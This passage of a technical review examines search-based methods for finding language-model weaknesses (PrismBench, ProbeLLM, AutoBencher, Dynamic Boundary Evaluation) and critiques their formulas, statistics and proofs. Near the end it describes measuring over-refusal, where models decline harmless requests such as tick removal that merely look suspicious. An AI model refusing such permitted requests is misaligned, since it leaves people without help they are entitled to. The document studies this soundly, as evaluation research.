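$$\text{UCB1}(n) = \frac{v(n)}{N(n)} + C\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln \sum_{p} N(p)}{N(n)}}$$

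where $N(n)$ is the number of visits to the node and the sum covers visits to all its parents. Adding up the parents' visits slightly favours combined concepts. A node with two parents that have ten visits each gets a 14% larger bonus than an equally visited node with one such parent.

The first term contains another mistake. In the usual rule, this term is the average reward. Here $v(n)$ is already an average, so dividing it by the number of visits makes a value of 0.8 shrink to 0.08 after ten visits. Suppose a parent with 16 visits has two children, and $C = 1$:

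| | Value | Visits | Score with the usual rule | Score with the 2025 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child A | 0.8 | 10 | 1.327 | 0.607 |
| Child B | 0.2 | 6 | 0.880 | 0.713 |

The usual rule selects A, which has the much higher value, but the 2025 formula selects B. The problem gets worse as the search continues, because the first term shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of visits, while the bonus shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. The bonus eventually determines almost every choice, and the search spreads its visits nearly evenly.

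Both mistakes weaken the influence of earlier results. A tester can correct them by swapping the two probabilities and using $v(n)$ alone as the first term. The mistakes may be only in the paper, and the experiments may have used correct formulas. Readers can check this in the separate branch of the PrismBench repository that holds the paper's code, since the main branch contains an updated version.

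The design also lacks a formula for backup, the step that passes a result to the nodes above. If only the visited node's value changes, failures at "recursion, medium" have no effect on the value of "recursion, easy", and the search has less reason to return to that branch. If a node has several parents, the tester must also decide whether each parent gets the full reward or a share.

A phase ends when no node's value changes by more than a small tolerance over a set number of attempts. This condition is hard to meet when the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. In the example above, each visit in phase 2 changed the value by at least 0.275. One boundary node like this could keep the phase running, so a tester also needs a limit on the number of probes.

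### Results for five models

Majdinasab and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. All five models date from 2024, and current models are much stronger. Each figure is an average over three runs, and the tables don't show how much the runs differed.

In phase 1, the search grew about 150 nodes for GPT-4o, 142 for GPT-4o mini, 131 for Llama 405B and 50 for Llama 8B. Llama 8B rarely got beyond basic concepts and easy problems, so its tree stopped growing early. The table below gives the share of problems each model solved over the whole search.

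| Difficulty | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 405B | Llama 70B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Easy | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Medium | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Hard | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Very hard | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

Success falls as difficulty rises, with three exceptions. The largest exception is Llama 405B, which solved half of the hard problems but only 43% of the medium ones. Some difficulty labels may be wrong, or there may have been too few problems at one of the levels. The search oversamples weak areas, which probably lowers all of these rates.

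The number of nodes is a poor guide to ability. GPT-4o mini had a larger tree than Llama 405B in phase 1, but its success rate on hard problems was less than half of Llama 405B's. The search also adds nodes where the model does well in phase 1, but where it does badly in phases 2 and 3. Most of the nodes in Llama 8B's final tree came from phase 3, after repeated failures. The total over all three phases is therefore not very informative, and without a comparison with random probing, it can't show how much the search helped.

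A second table in the paper, which gives failure rates for each concept, doesn't match the first. It shows no failures for GPT-4o on any concept at the two easiest levels, but in the first table GPT-4o solves only 83% and 73% of problems at those levels. For GPT-4o mini, the second table gives failure rates of 0.88 to 0.90 on hard and very hard problems, which would mean a success rate of about 0.11, but the first table gives 0.21 and 0.24. The tables may differ because they treat repaired programs differently.

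Repairs were common even on the simplest problems. GPT-4o's tree had about 15 very easy nodes, and the Problem Fixer ran 4.67 times on average. Majdinasab and colleagues see this, together with the high success rate, as evidence that GPT-4o is good at repairing programs. But GPT-4o needed repairs on nearly a third of problems as easy as "Even or Odd", which suggests that something else was going wrong, perhaps in the tests.

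### Telling concepts apart

PrismBench is supposed to find the concepts that each model struggles with. This table summarises the failure rates for the ten concepts:

| | Very easy and easy | Medium | Hard and very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 for all ten | 0 for five, 0.75 for five | 0.66 to 0.67 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 for six, 0.60 for four | 0 for one, 0.53 for nine | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Llama 405B | 0 for six, 0.50 for four | 0 for one, 0.85 for nine | 0.64 to 0.73 |
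| Llama 70B | 0.77 to 0.82 | 0.81 to 1 | 1 |
| Llama 8B | 0.77 to 0.79 | 0.92 to 1 | 1 |

Failure rates differ much more between difficulty levels than between concepts. On hard and very hard problems, GPT-4o fails 66% or 67% of the time for every concept. These figures are too similar to come from ten separate sets of problems. If each concept had its own 50 problems, chance would typically move each rate by about seven percentage points, even if GPT-4o found every concept equally hard.

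This is probably because the same problems count towards many concepts. PrismBench calculates a concept's success rate from every node that includes it, so one failure on a problem with four concepts lowers four rates. The repeated figures of 0.75, 0.53 and 0.85 at medium difficulty also suggest that most of the column's figures come from a few shared problems.

Overlap between the concepts would have to be almost complete to produce such similar rates. If every problem used four of the ten concepts, chosen at random, and the model failed whenever one of them was recursion, then recursion would have a failure rate of 100% and every other concept about 33%. The weakness would still be obvious. Either all ten of GPT-4o's figures come from nearly the same problems, or the paper's rates don't measure what their labels suggest. Either way, they can't be used to rank concepts by difficulty.

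Averaging over all difficulty levels gives larger differences. GPT-4o solved 60% of problems involving functions but only 32% of those involving dynamic programming, which was also the weakest or second-weakest concept for the other four models. Part of this gap may come from difficulty, because GPT-4o's trees have many dynamic programming nodes at deeper levels, where the problems are harder. This would lower the average even if dynamic programming were no harder than other concepts at the same difficulty level.

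The search hardly concentrated on particular concepts. An equal split among the ten would have given each a 10% share. In phase 2, GPT-4o's shares ranged from 8.2% for loops to 11.9% for sorting, and Llama 405B's ranged from 8.0% to 13.6%. Majdinasab and colleagues list dynamic programming as a weakness of Llama 405B partly because of a high share in phase 2, but its share was the lowest, at 8.0%. The mistaken UCB formula would produce such even shares, but they could also mean that the models had no strong weaknesses in particular concepts.

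The results for pairs of concepts rest on even less data. Llama 8B solved every problem that combined conditionals with functions, but the search visited that pair only 1.5 times per run on average. The search never visited conditionals with error handling, yet the chart of success rates shows 0.00 for that pair, as if the model had failed. Readers have to check the separate chart of visits to tell an untested pair from a weak one.

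The analysis of individual failures is more useful to a developer. Llama 405B's programs often had the right logic but called functions that don't exist, misused built-in data types or ignored the required output format, so the system rejected them. GPT-4o made more errors in the algorithms, especially in dynamic programming, where the search recorded an average of 35.8 such errors per run. The two models would need different fixes even if their failure rates were the same. However, GPT-4o analyzed the failures, including its own, and the error counts depend on how many problems of each kind the search happened to generate.

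A tester who wants to compare concepts could begin with a fixed grid. Testing each of the ten concepts alone at all five levels requires 50 nodes, and 20 problems per node would use 1,000 probes. Each failure rate would have a standard error of up to 11 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a large weakness. The tree search could use the remaining probes to test combinations of concepts.

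The grid would also show whether the model has trouble combining concepts. If it passes 80% of recursion problems and 90% of sorting problems at one level, and the two kinds of mistake are independent, it should pass about 72% of problems that need both. A much lower rate would suggest that combining the two causes extra difficulty.

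## Searching over individual questions: ProbeLLM

Each node in ProbeLLM is a question that the target model has already answered, so the tester doesn't need a list of topics. Huang and colleagues released the paper as a preprint in February 2026, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted it later that year. The results below come from the conference version.

### Two trees with the same seeds

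ProbeLLM first gives the target model questions from an existing benchmark until the model has failed a set number of them. Each failed question becomes a seed in two separate trees. The broad tree, which Huang and colleagues call Macro, is for finding weaknesses in new areas, and the local tree, Micro, is for exploring around failures the search has already found.

Seeding takes longer for a strong model. If the model passes 95% of the benchmark, finding ten failures takes about 200 questions, which the algorithm doesn't count toward its budget. Faulty benchmark items can also become seeds.

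Each probe is one round of Monte Carlo tree search, with an extra first step that uses the UCB rule to choose between the two trees. The search then moves down the chosen tree until it reaches a node with room for another child, and adds a new question there. A judge model marks the target model's answer to that question.

The search counts each node's visits and failures, so the average reward in the UCB rule is the node's failure rate. This is a true average, unlike the first term in PrismBench's 2025 formula. Huang and colleagues call the constant that scales the bonus $\beta$, and the *MCTS Search Engine* page of ProbeLLM's documentation gives its default as $\sqrt{2}$.

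The paper and the documentation define the counts differently. In the paper, a node's counts cover only the questions generated from it, so a new question starts with the same score whether the model passed or failed it. The documented code also counts the question's own result, which makes better use of the evidence.

ProbeLLM caps the number of children a node can have. The search adds a child to the first node it reaches that is below the cap, so it uses the UCB rule only to choose among the children of a full node. Unlike the limit in the aircraft search, this cap is fixed, so only a few variations can branch directly from a seed. Later variations are made from earlier ones and may drift away from the original weakness.

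### Writing and marking a question

In the local tree, the generator changes the selected question slightly. It might replace a name or a property, or only change the wording. In an example from *Core Concepts*, another ProbeLLM documentation page, a model gets the capital of France wrong, and the generator then asks for the same fact in other words or as a multiple-choice question. Replacing France with Portugal would test a different fact. If a model fails five rewordings of a question because it doesn't know one fact, those failures reveal only one gap.

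In the broad tree, the generator gets five earlier failures and has to write a question on a topic far from all of them. The toolkit picks the five using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. It starts with a random failure and keeps adding the one farthest from those it has already picked.

In the documented code, the generator doesn't receive the selected node when it writes a broad question. The new question may therefore have nothing in common with its parent, in which case the parent's failure rate gives little information about it. For broad search, a plain list of questions would probably work as well as a tree.

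The generator can search the web or run Python to write the question and work out the reference answer. If its code still fails after three retries, ProbeLLM discards the question and doesn't count it toward the budget. Human annotators rated about 94% of a sample of reference answers as correct. The judge model, GPT-5.2 in the experiments, grades facts strictly but allows differences in wording.

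The toolkit sends the target model only the question, without any tools, so the target must reason through problems that the generator may have solved with Python. One failure mode in the paper involves long chains of operations on 32-bit numbers. This weakness may matter little in a product where the model can run code.

### Four probes in numbers

Suppose each node can have two children. The seeds are a question about radioactive half-life (A) and one about contract law (B), and the search has made ten probes. In the broad tree, the target model has failed four of six new questions. In the local tree, it has failed both variations of A (A1 and A2) and one of the two variations of B (B1 but not B2). The example uses $\beta = \sqrt{2}$ and leaves out the seeds' own failures.

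| Probe | Broad: failures / probes | Score | Local: failures / probes | Score | Tree chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 4 / 6 | 1.543 | 3 / 4 | 1.823 | Local | Pass |
| 12 | 4 / 6 | 1.561 | 3 / 5 | 1.579 | Local | Pass |
| 13 | 4 / 6 | 1.577 | 3 / 6 | 1.410 | Broad | Fail |
| 14 | 5 / 7 | 1.570 | 3 / 6 | 1.425 | Broad | |

For probe 11, the local tree has the higher score. Inside it, A scores 2.177 and B scores 1.677, so the search moves to A. A already has its maximum of two children, and their scores are equal, so the search takes A1. The generator writes a variation of A1, perhaps with a different half-life, and the model passes. A1 now has 1 failure in 2 visits, A has 2 in 3, and the local tree has 3 in 5.

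After that pass, A scores 1.702 and B scores 1.769, so the search moves to B and then to B1, the variation that the model failed. The model passes the new question too. The broad tree takes the lead for probe 13, and the generator writes a question on a new subject, such as tax law. The model fails it, and the broad tree gets probe 14 as well.

### From failures to failure modes

ProbeLLM groups failures using both the question and a description of what went wrong in the answer, because grouping by question text alone would mostly sort them by subject. GPT-5.2 writes the descriptions, and an embedding model converts each question and its description together into one list of numbers. Failures with similar subjects and mistakes end up close together. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then looks for dense groups and leaves isolated failures unassigned.

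A language model describes each cluster using a few failures from the centre, which show the typical mistake, and others from the edge, each paired with the most similar question that the target model passed. For example, the target model might fail a half-life question when the elapsed time is two and a half half-lives but pass when it is exactly two. The pair shows that the problem is with fractional powers rather than with radioactivity in general.

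One cluster in the paper concerns database design. The task was to design tables for a library so that updates wouldn't make them inconsistent. The model created a separate table for authors but also kept an author column in the books table, so anyone correcting an author's name would have to do it in both. A developer learns much more from this than from a low score on databases. However, Huang and colleagues intended to limit ProbeLLM to questions with well-defined answers, and a design task like this has many acceptable ones.

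In five models for which the paper gives figures, HDBSCAN left between 32% and 51% of failures outside any cluster. The clusters are small. Llama 3.1 8B had 19, averaging 12.6 failures each, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 11, averaging 13.6.

To check whether the clusters depend on the algorithm's settings, Huang and colleagues tried five values for each of two settings. For every pair of failures that shared a cluster under at least one combination, they calculated how often the pair stayed together. The averages for four models ranged from 0.55 to 0.82. They call this high consistency, but at 0.55 a pair is apart in almost half of the combinations on average. The minimum cluster size ranged from 3 to 15, and at 15 the algorithm would have to merge or drop most clusters of the sizes above. The number of failure modes therefore depends partly on the settings the tester chooses.

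A theorem in the paper is meant to show that local search can confirm a failure mode from a single failure. If a model fails each variation of a question with probability at least $p$, it will fail at least one of $n$ independent variations with probability at least $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.3$ and five variations, this bound is 83%. But a model that failed 30% of all questions at random would give the same result around any failure, so one more failure doesn't establish a pattern. A tester should check that the failure rate is higher near the original question than elsewhere.

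### Error rates for 12 models

Huang and colleagues tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025 with GPT-5.2 as the generator. They took seeds from MMLU, HellaSwag, SuperGLUE (language understanding), MBPP (short Python programs) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Each model got 100 probes per benchmark, or 500 in total. The table gives the percentage of new questions that each of six of these models failed.

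| | MMLU | SuperGLUE | MBPP | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 36 | 31 | 32 | 46 | 40 | 37 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47 | 39 | 39 | 35 | 39 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 36 | 43 | 46 | 41 | 43 | 42 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68 | 50 | 62 | 59 | 54 | 59 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65 | 65 | 76 | 71 | 56 | 67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 71 | 90 | 75 | 78 | 80 |

GPT-oss-20b had the lowest average of the 12 models and Llama 3.1 8B the highest. Each model answered different questions, and the search was designed to find ones that model would fail, so these averages aren't error rates on the benchmarks themselves.

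The figures are also less precise than they look. A percentage based on 100 independent questions has a standard error of up to 5 points, and variations of one question tend to fail together, which increases the uncertainty. In the paper's comparison of model generations, GPT-4o mini's rates on the four shared benchmarks were 71%, 57%, 65% and 57%. Its MBPP rate there is 11 points lower than in the table.

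### Depth, tools and the choice of tree

Failure rates rose with depth in the tree on four of the five benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, the rate dropped slightly at depth 4, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the search may have started to produce redundant questions. The generator may get better at finding weaknesses as it builds on earlier questions, which would explain the general rise. But the search also goes deeper mainly where the model has already failed, so failure rates would rise with depth even if the generator didn't improve. To separate the two effects, a tester could extend randomly chosen nodes to the same depth.

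Questions that the generator built with Python or web search also exposed more failures than rewordings did. This may be because those questions were harder, or because the target model had no tools.

Huang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a model's error rate and how its probes were split between the two trees, which they take as support for adaptive allocation. But the UCB rule responds to the difference between the two trees' failure rates, not their overall level. A model that fails 80% of questions in both trees should get the same even split as one that fails 30% in both. We would therefore expect no consistent relationship whether or not the allocation helps.

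The split of probes between the two trees is more informative. The UCB rule pushes their scores towards equality, so the tree with the higher failure rate gets more probes until its smaller bonus cancels its advantage. With 100 probes and the default $\beta$, a 15-point difference in failure rate leads to a split of about 66 to 34. Ministral 14B's split on HellaSwag was 82% broad and 18% local, which corresponds to a difference of about 38 points. All 12 models had more broad than local probes on HellaSwag. The average share of broad probes was 70% there and between 46% and 58% on each of the other benchmarks. On HellaSwag, new topics therefore seem to have exposed more failures than variations on the seeds, provided the experiments used the default $\beta$.

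The paper also treats the split, which results from the search, as if it were $\beta$, a setting the tester chooses. The analysis doesn't compare different values of $\beta$, so it can't show how sensitive ProbeLLM is to that setting.

### What a search costs

A new question cost less than $0.10 on average, including the target model's answer and the marking. Broad questions cost between $0.078 and $0.086, depending on the benchmark. Local questions cost between $0.048 on HellaSwag and $0.097 on MMLU, where the target model's input and output made up more than half of the tokens.

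At these prices, the 500 probes for one model cost less than $50. At $0.097 per question, finding one failure costs about 12 cents for a model that fails 80% of the time and 26 cents for one that fails 37%. The UCB rule does not account for these costs. A tester with a fixed budget could compare failures per dollar instead, which would favour local questions on HellaSwag and broad ones on MMLU.

### Older and newer models

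In another experiment, Huang and colleagues compared successive models from OpenAI and Mistral. They used four of the benchmarks, leaving out HellaSwag.

| | Release | Average error rate | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 75% | 16 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 63% | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 36% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 29% | 5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | September 2023 | 81% | 16 |
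| Mistral 7B | May 2024 | 78% | 20 |
| Ministral 8B | October 2024 | 74% | 19 |
| Ministral 3 8B | December 2025 | 57% | 16 |

ProbeLLM concludes that newer models fail in fewer and more specialised ways. One of GPT-5.2's clusters, for example, was about hyperfine splitting in a type of spectroscopy used to study unpaired electrons. Error rates fell in both families, but the cluster counts are weaker evidence. At 100 probes per benchmark, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed about 300 questions and GPT-5.2 about 115. HDBSCAN needs a minimum number of similar failures to form a cluster, so it tends to find fewer clusters in a smaller set of failures, even if the weaknesses are just as varied.

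In the Mistral family, the oldest and newest models both had 16 clusters, although the newest model's error rate was 24 points lower. GPT-5.2 had ten clusters instead of five in separate runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B as generators.

The same problem affects the main experiment, where models with higher error rates had more clusters (a correlation of 0.864). Huang and colleagues see this as a sign that the number of clusters measures how diverse the failures are. But every model had the same number of probes, so a higher error rate also meant more failures to cluster. A fairer comparison would draw the same number of failures from each model before clustering.

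The specialised topics may also partly reflect the search. Broad search prompts the generator for questions far from earlier failures, which could lead it to obscure subjects whichever model is being tested.

### Training on the failures

Huang and colleagues also used the failures ProbeLLM found to train two models. They mixed the failed questions with some the model had answered correctly, so that it wouldn't lose existing abilities. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones. The model gave eight answers per question, and GPT-5.2 gave each a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if not.

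Performance on a set of questions with high failure rates improved as the training set grew to between 150 and 200 examples, then fell slightly. Performance on unused questions from the original benchmarks stayed about the same. Training on a small number of targeted examples therefore seems to help with the kind of question ProbeLLM finds, without obvious damage elsewhere.

It is less clear how far the improvement extends, because the difficult test questions also came from ProbeLLM. If variations of the same seed appear in both the training and test sets, a model can improve by learning one fact or procedure. Keeping whole failure modes out of the training set would test whether the improvement carries over to other weaknesses. Scores can also improve without any training. A question that the model answers correctly half the time may enter the test set after one wrong answer, and the model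 may then get it right on the next attempt. Asking the model the same questions again before training would measure this effect.

### Does the search converge on the weakest area?

Huang and colleagues give a proof that the search's average regret approaches zero as the budget grows. Regret is the number of failures the search misses by not always probing the area with the highest failure rate:

$$R_T = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}[\mu_{i_t}]$$

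Here $T$ is the number of probes, $\mu^*$ is the highest failure rate of any area and $\mu_{i_t}$ is the failure rate of the area that the search chose for probe $t$. The proof starts from a standard result for bandits. After $n$ visits to a node, the expected number of times the UCB rule has chosen a worse child is at most

$$\frac{8 \ln n}{\Delta^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between that child's failure rate and the best child's. Suppose the target model fails 60% of questions in one branch and 40% in another, so $\Delta = 0.2$. With $n = 100$, the first term is $8 \times 4.605 / 0.04$, or about 921. The bound therefore allows the search to choose the worse branch 921 times out of 100, which says nothing. It drops below the number of visits only after about 1,460 visits to the same node. With 100 visits, the gap would have to exceed 62 percentage points before the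 bound ruled anything out.

The rule does better in practice than this bound suggests, but the benefit is still small. With the default $\beta$, the two scores in this example are equal when the better branch has had about 71 of the 100 probes. That split finds about 54 failures, compared with 50 from an even split and 60 from always choosing the better branch. With $\beta = 0.5$, the split would be about 88 to 12 and would find nearly 58 failures, but a few unlucky early results could lead the search to neglect a good branch.

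The proof also relies on a bandit bound that assumes each option's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and a larger budget doesn't make that true. In a tree, a branch's reward depends on which nodes the search chooses below it, and those choices change as results come in. *POLY-HOOT* (2020), a paper on tree search with continuous actions, describes how this makes the rewards drift. ProbeLLM adds two more sources of drift. Variations around a seed can use up a weakness, and broad questions have to move away from failures already found. A branch's failure rate over the first 50 probes may therefore be a poor predictor of its rate over the next 50.

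*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) gives an extreme example of this problem, in which the best reward lies at the end of a long path. Leaving the path at the first step earns almost as much, and leaving it later earns less and less, so the path looks worse the further the search follows it. As the path gets longer, the number of attempts before the search first reaches the best reward grows faster than any fixed number of nested exponentials. Even with a larger exploration bonus, a path of 20 steps takes more than $10^{156{,}837}$ attempts. ProbeLLM's trees are much shallower, but a similar problem could occur if the target model fails almost every question of some narrow kind and passes most of the questions that lead there.

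Huang and colleagues cite this work and respond that local probing makes estimates more stable by reducing variance. But the rewards in Coquelin and Munos's example are deterministic, so there is no variance to reduce. The estimates are misleading because the search has explored the wrong parts of the tree.

The proof also relies on a 2006 analysis of tree search by Kocsis and Szepesvári. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found that a key step in that analysis requires independence that doesn't hold. They proved convergence for a different bonus, proportional to $N^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $\sqrt{\ln N / n}$, where $N$ is the number of visits to the parent and $n$ is the number of visits to the child. According to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), the 2019 proof covers only environments where an action always has the same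 outcome, and later work extended it to random outcomes.

For a child with 10 visits, the two bonuses are 1.0 and 0.68 when the parent has 100 visits, and 3.2 and 0.96 when it has 10,000. The larger bonus makes the search return to neglected branches, which ensures convergence in the long run. In a search of 100 probes, the larger bonus would spread them even more evenly than the default does.

Even a correct proof would concern a different goal from the one Huang and colleagues set for ProbeLLM. Average regret reaches zero when the search spends nearly all its probes on the area with the highest failure rate. Their utility function caps the credit for each failure mode, so those probes earn no further credit once they reach the cap.

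## Choosing the reward and the difficulty for each model

ProbeLLM's reward doesn't match its goal. Huang and colleagues propose a utility function that caps the credit for each failure mode, but the search gives every failure the same reward, even when it has already found others of the same kind. ProbeLLM groups failures into modes only after the search ends, so the reward can't depend on whether a failure's mode is new.

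Suppose the cap is 10. The target model fails 80% of the variations on one question, all in the same way, and 40% of questions on new subjects, each in a different way. Fifty local probes produce 40 failures but score only 10, while fifty broad probes produce 20 failures and score 20. The UCB rule still favours the local tree, because its failure rate is twice as high. Only the generator's instructions for broad questions encourage variety.

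A tester could narrow this gap by grouping the failures after, say, every 50 probes and giving no reward for a failure mode that has reached its cap. A branch's reward would then drop as its modes reached their caps, so the search would need to give recent results more weight. Early groupings would also be unreliable because they would be based on few failures.

### What each reward makes the search do

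| Reward | What the search does | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Success, weighted by difficulty | Moves up from easy items until the model gets stuck | Depends on correct difficulty labels, and spends many probes on what the model can do |
| Failure rate | Collects as many failures as possible | Drifts towards faulty or impossible items and repeats one weakness |
| Closeness to a 50% pass rate | Looks for the limit of the model's ability | Needs repeated attempts, and ignores items the model always fails |
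| Partial credit for near misses | Gets guidance before it has found any failure | Can settle for near misses |
| Novelty or coverage | Looks for new topics or unexpected results | Treats noise and obscure subjects as discoveries |

PrismBench uses the first reward in phase 1 and a version of the second in phase 2.

Rewarding failures also rewards faulty items, and even a small share of faulty items can produce many false failures. If 5% of items have a wrong reference answer and the target model fails 10% of the others, about a third of all recorded failures are false, even before the search starts to favour the faulty items.

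A reward for pass rates near 50% steers the search away from items that the model always fails, both faulty and valid. Losing the valid ones is a drawback for a developer, who may most want to know about mistakes the model makes every time. The reward can also favor items whose pass rate is near 50% only because the model is guessing between two options, or because the verifier accepts an answer on one attempt and rejects the same answer on the next.

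Partial credit helps when failures are rare, as the distance between aircraft did in the collision avoidance tests, but too much of it can steer the search away from real failures. If a failure scores 1 and a near miss scores 0.5, a branch with 60% near misses and no failures averages 0.30, while a branch with 25% failures and no near misses averages 0.25. The search then favors the branch without failures.

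### Optimising for several properties

A tester can also combine several rewards. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, began by listing the properties they wanted in a benchmark and then searched for topics that had them. For tests of ability, they maximised

$$J = \text{novelty} + \beta_1 \cdot \text{difficulty} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{separability}$$

and considered only topics that were important enough. They set $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 10$ to bring the three terms to similar sizes.

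- **Difficulty** is the error rate of the best model.
- **Separability** is the average distance between each model's accuracy and the mean. If three models score 80%, 60% and 40%, difficulty is 0.2 and separability is about 0.13.
- **Novelty** measures how far the ranking of models departs from what existing benchmarks predict. It is 1 minus the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracies.
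- **Salience**, the test of importance, required a topic's Wikipedia article to have at least 500,000 views. For mathematics, people judged the topics instead.

Novelty alone would be a poor reward, because questions with random reference answers would rank the models more or less at random, and that ranking would look novel. Separability gives some protection, because all models would do about equally badly on such questions.

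In each of AutoBencher's eight rounds, GPT-4 proposed five topics and wrote 50 questions on each topic that passed the salience filter. It was given one target model's accuracy on earlier topics, so it could look for harder ones. It could also consult Wikipedia or run Python, which let it write questions it couldn't have answered unaided. Novelty and separability require results from every model, so they affected only the final choice among the proposed topics. AutoBencher's reward therefore differs from its goal too, because the search looks only for difficulty.

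GPT-4 wrote harder questions when it saw earlier results. In history, the best model got 10% of the human-written questions wrong, 26% of those GPT-4 wrote without seeing earlier results, and 44% of those it wrote after seeing them. In economics, the figures were 6%, 21% and 32%. In Li and colleagues' table, the best model got 61% of the human-written multilingual questions wrong and only 11% of AutoBencher's, although they report that AutoBencher improved on human-written benchmarks in every domain.

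The search also found surprising gaps. For example, Google's Gemini Pro ranked about sixth on the human-written economics questions but sixteenth on questions about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. A run cost about $15. Human checkers found errors in about 5% of the questions and answers, and in 7.2% of those on science, so some of the measured difficulty comes from errors in the test.

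### Why boundary items are the most informative

If the goal is to measure ability, the one-parameter model shows which items to look for. When a model's ability rises by a small amount, its chance of passing an item rises by $P(1-P)$ times that amount. The result of a single attempt varies at random, with variance $P(1-P)$. An item's information is the square of the first quantity divided by the second:

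$$I = \frac{[P(1-P)]^2}{P(1-P)} = P(1-P)$$

An answer to an item with a pass rate of 0.9 gives 0.09 of information about the model's ability, a little over a third of the 0.25 from a boundary item, which has a pass rate of 0.5. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Reducing it to 0.3 takes about 45 answers to boundary items but about 124 to items with a pass rate of 0.9.

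Which items are most informative depends on the model. In the table below, a weak model has an ability of −1 and a strong one has an ability of 2.

| Item difficulty | Weak model: pass rate | Weak model: information | Strong model: pass rate | Strong model: information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
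| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The weak model should get the item with difficulty −1 and the strong model the one with difficulty 2. A search that rewards failures would instead give both models the hardest item, and under the one-parameter item response model it would do the same for every model and every pool. Searching for a particular model's weak spots makes sense only because real models don't all find the same items hardest.

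ATLAS, the adaptive test by Li and colleagues, chooses from a pool with known difficulties, but a search that writes new items has to estimate each pass rate by asking the question several times. It can then use the reward

$$r = 1 - 2\,|\hat{p} - 0.5|$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed pass rate. The reward is 1 at 50% and 0 at both extremes. It falls faster than the information does: an item with a pass rate of 0.7 earns 60% of the maximum reward but gives 84% of the maximum information. With only one attempt per item, $\hat{p}$ is always 0 or 1, so every item earns nothing.

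### The item bank in Dynamic Boundary Evaluation

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses this reward in a method called Dynamic Boundary Evaluation. The method has a bank of items with known difficulties, a search for new boundary items, and a procedure for testing new models. It tests whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless requests that look suspicious, follow instructions with constraints, and keep to a correct answer when the user insists on a wrong one.

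Each item combines a basic request with up to three "skills", which are changes meant to make the request harder. For example, a skill might add urgency and a demand to skip the warnings to a question about how to remove a tick from a dog. The request is still harmless, but a cautious model is more likely to refuse it. For instructions with constraints, a skill might require an answer of 80 to 120 words. That category has 823 basic requests and 83 skills, while the category for refusal of harmful requests has 875 basic requests and 397 skills.

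For each category, the researchers made 500 random combinations and planned to test each one 40 times on nine reference models. They started with 14 attempts per model and dropped an item if every model had passed or failed all 14, which saved an average of 15% of the computation. They then kept the items that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time, leaving 183 to 416 items per category.

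They didn't filter items by average pass rate, because the average can look usable even when no model is near its boundary on the item. For example, if eight models always pass an item and the ninth always fails it, the average is 89%, but the results don't show where the item belongs on the scale.

Finally, they fitted the one-parameter model to the results. This table gives the reference models' abilities in each category, based on all 500 items. Zero is the average of the nine models, and higher scores are better.

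| Reference model | Refusing harmful requests | Answering harmless requests | Resisting pressure | Following constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 1.41 | −1.35 | 1.39 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.26 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 1.05 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.09 | −0.17 | 2.21 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.12 | 0.82 | −1.72 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.16 | 0.62 | −2.45 | −0.39 |
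| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.31 | −0.31 | −0.50 | −1.21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.38 | 0.56 | −0.80 | 0.58 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | −0.77 | −0.42 | −0.41 | −1.00 |

Qwen3 30B-A3B is the best at refusing harmful requests and the worst at answering harmless ones, so a single safety score would hide a large difference. The researchers keep the four scales separate.

Leaving out one model at a time and recalculating the difficulties tested how much the scale depends on the choice of reference models. The order of the items hardly changed (the lowest rank correlation was 0.978), and the ability of the omitted model moved by at most 0.082. The difficulty of an individual item typically shifted by only about 0.1, but in every category at least one item moved by more than 10 units.

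### Searching for boundary items

The search treats the choice of request, the number of skills and the choice of skills as linked bandit problems. It doesn't build a tree. Each round works as follows:

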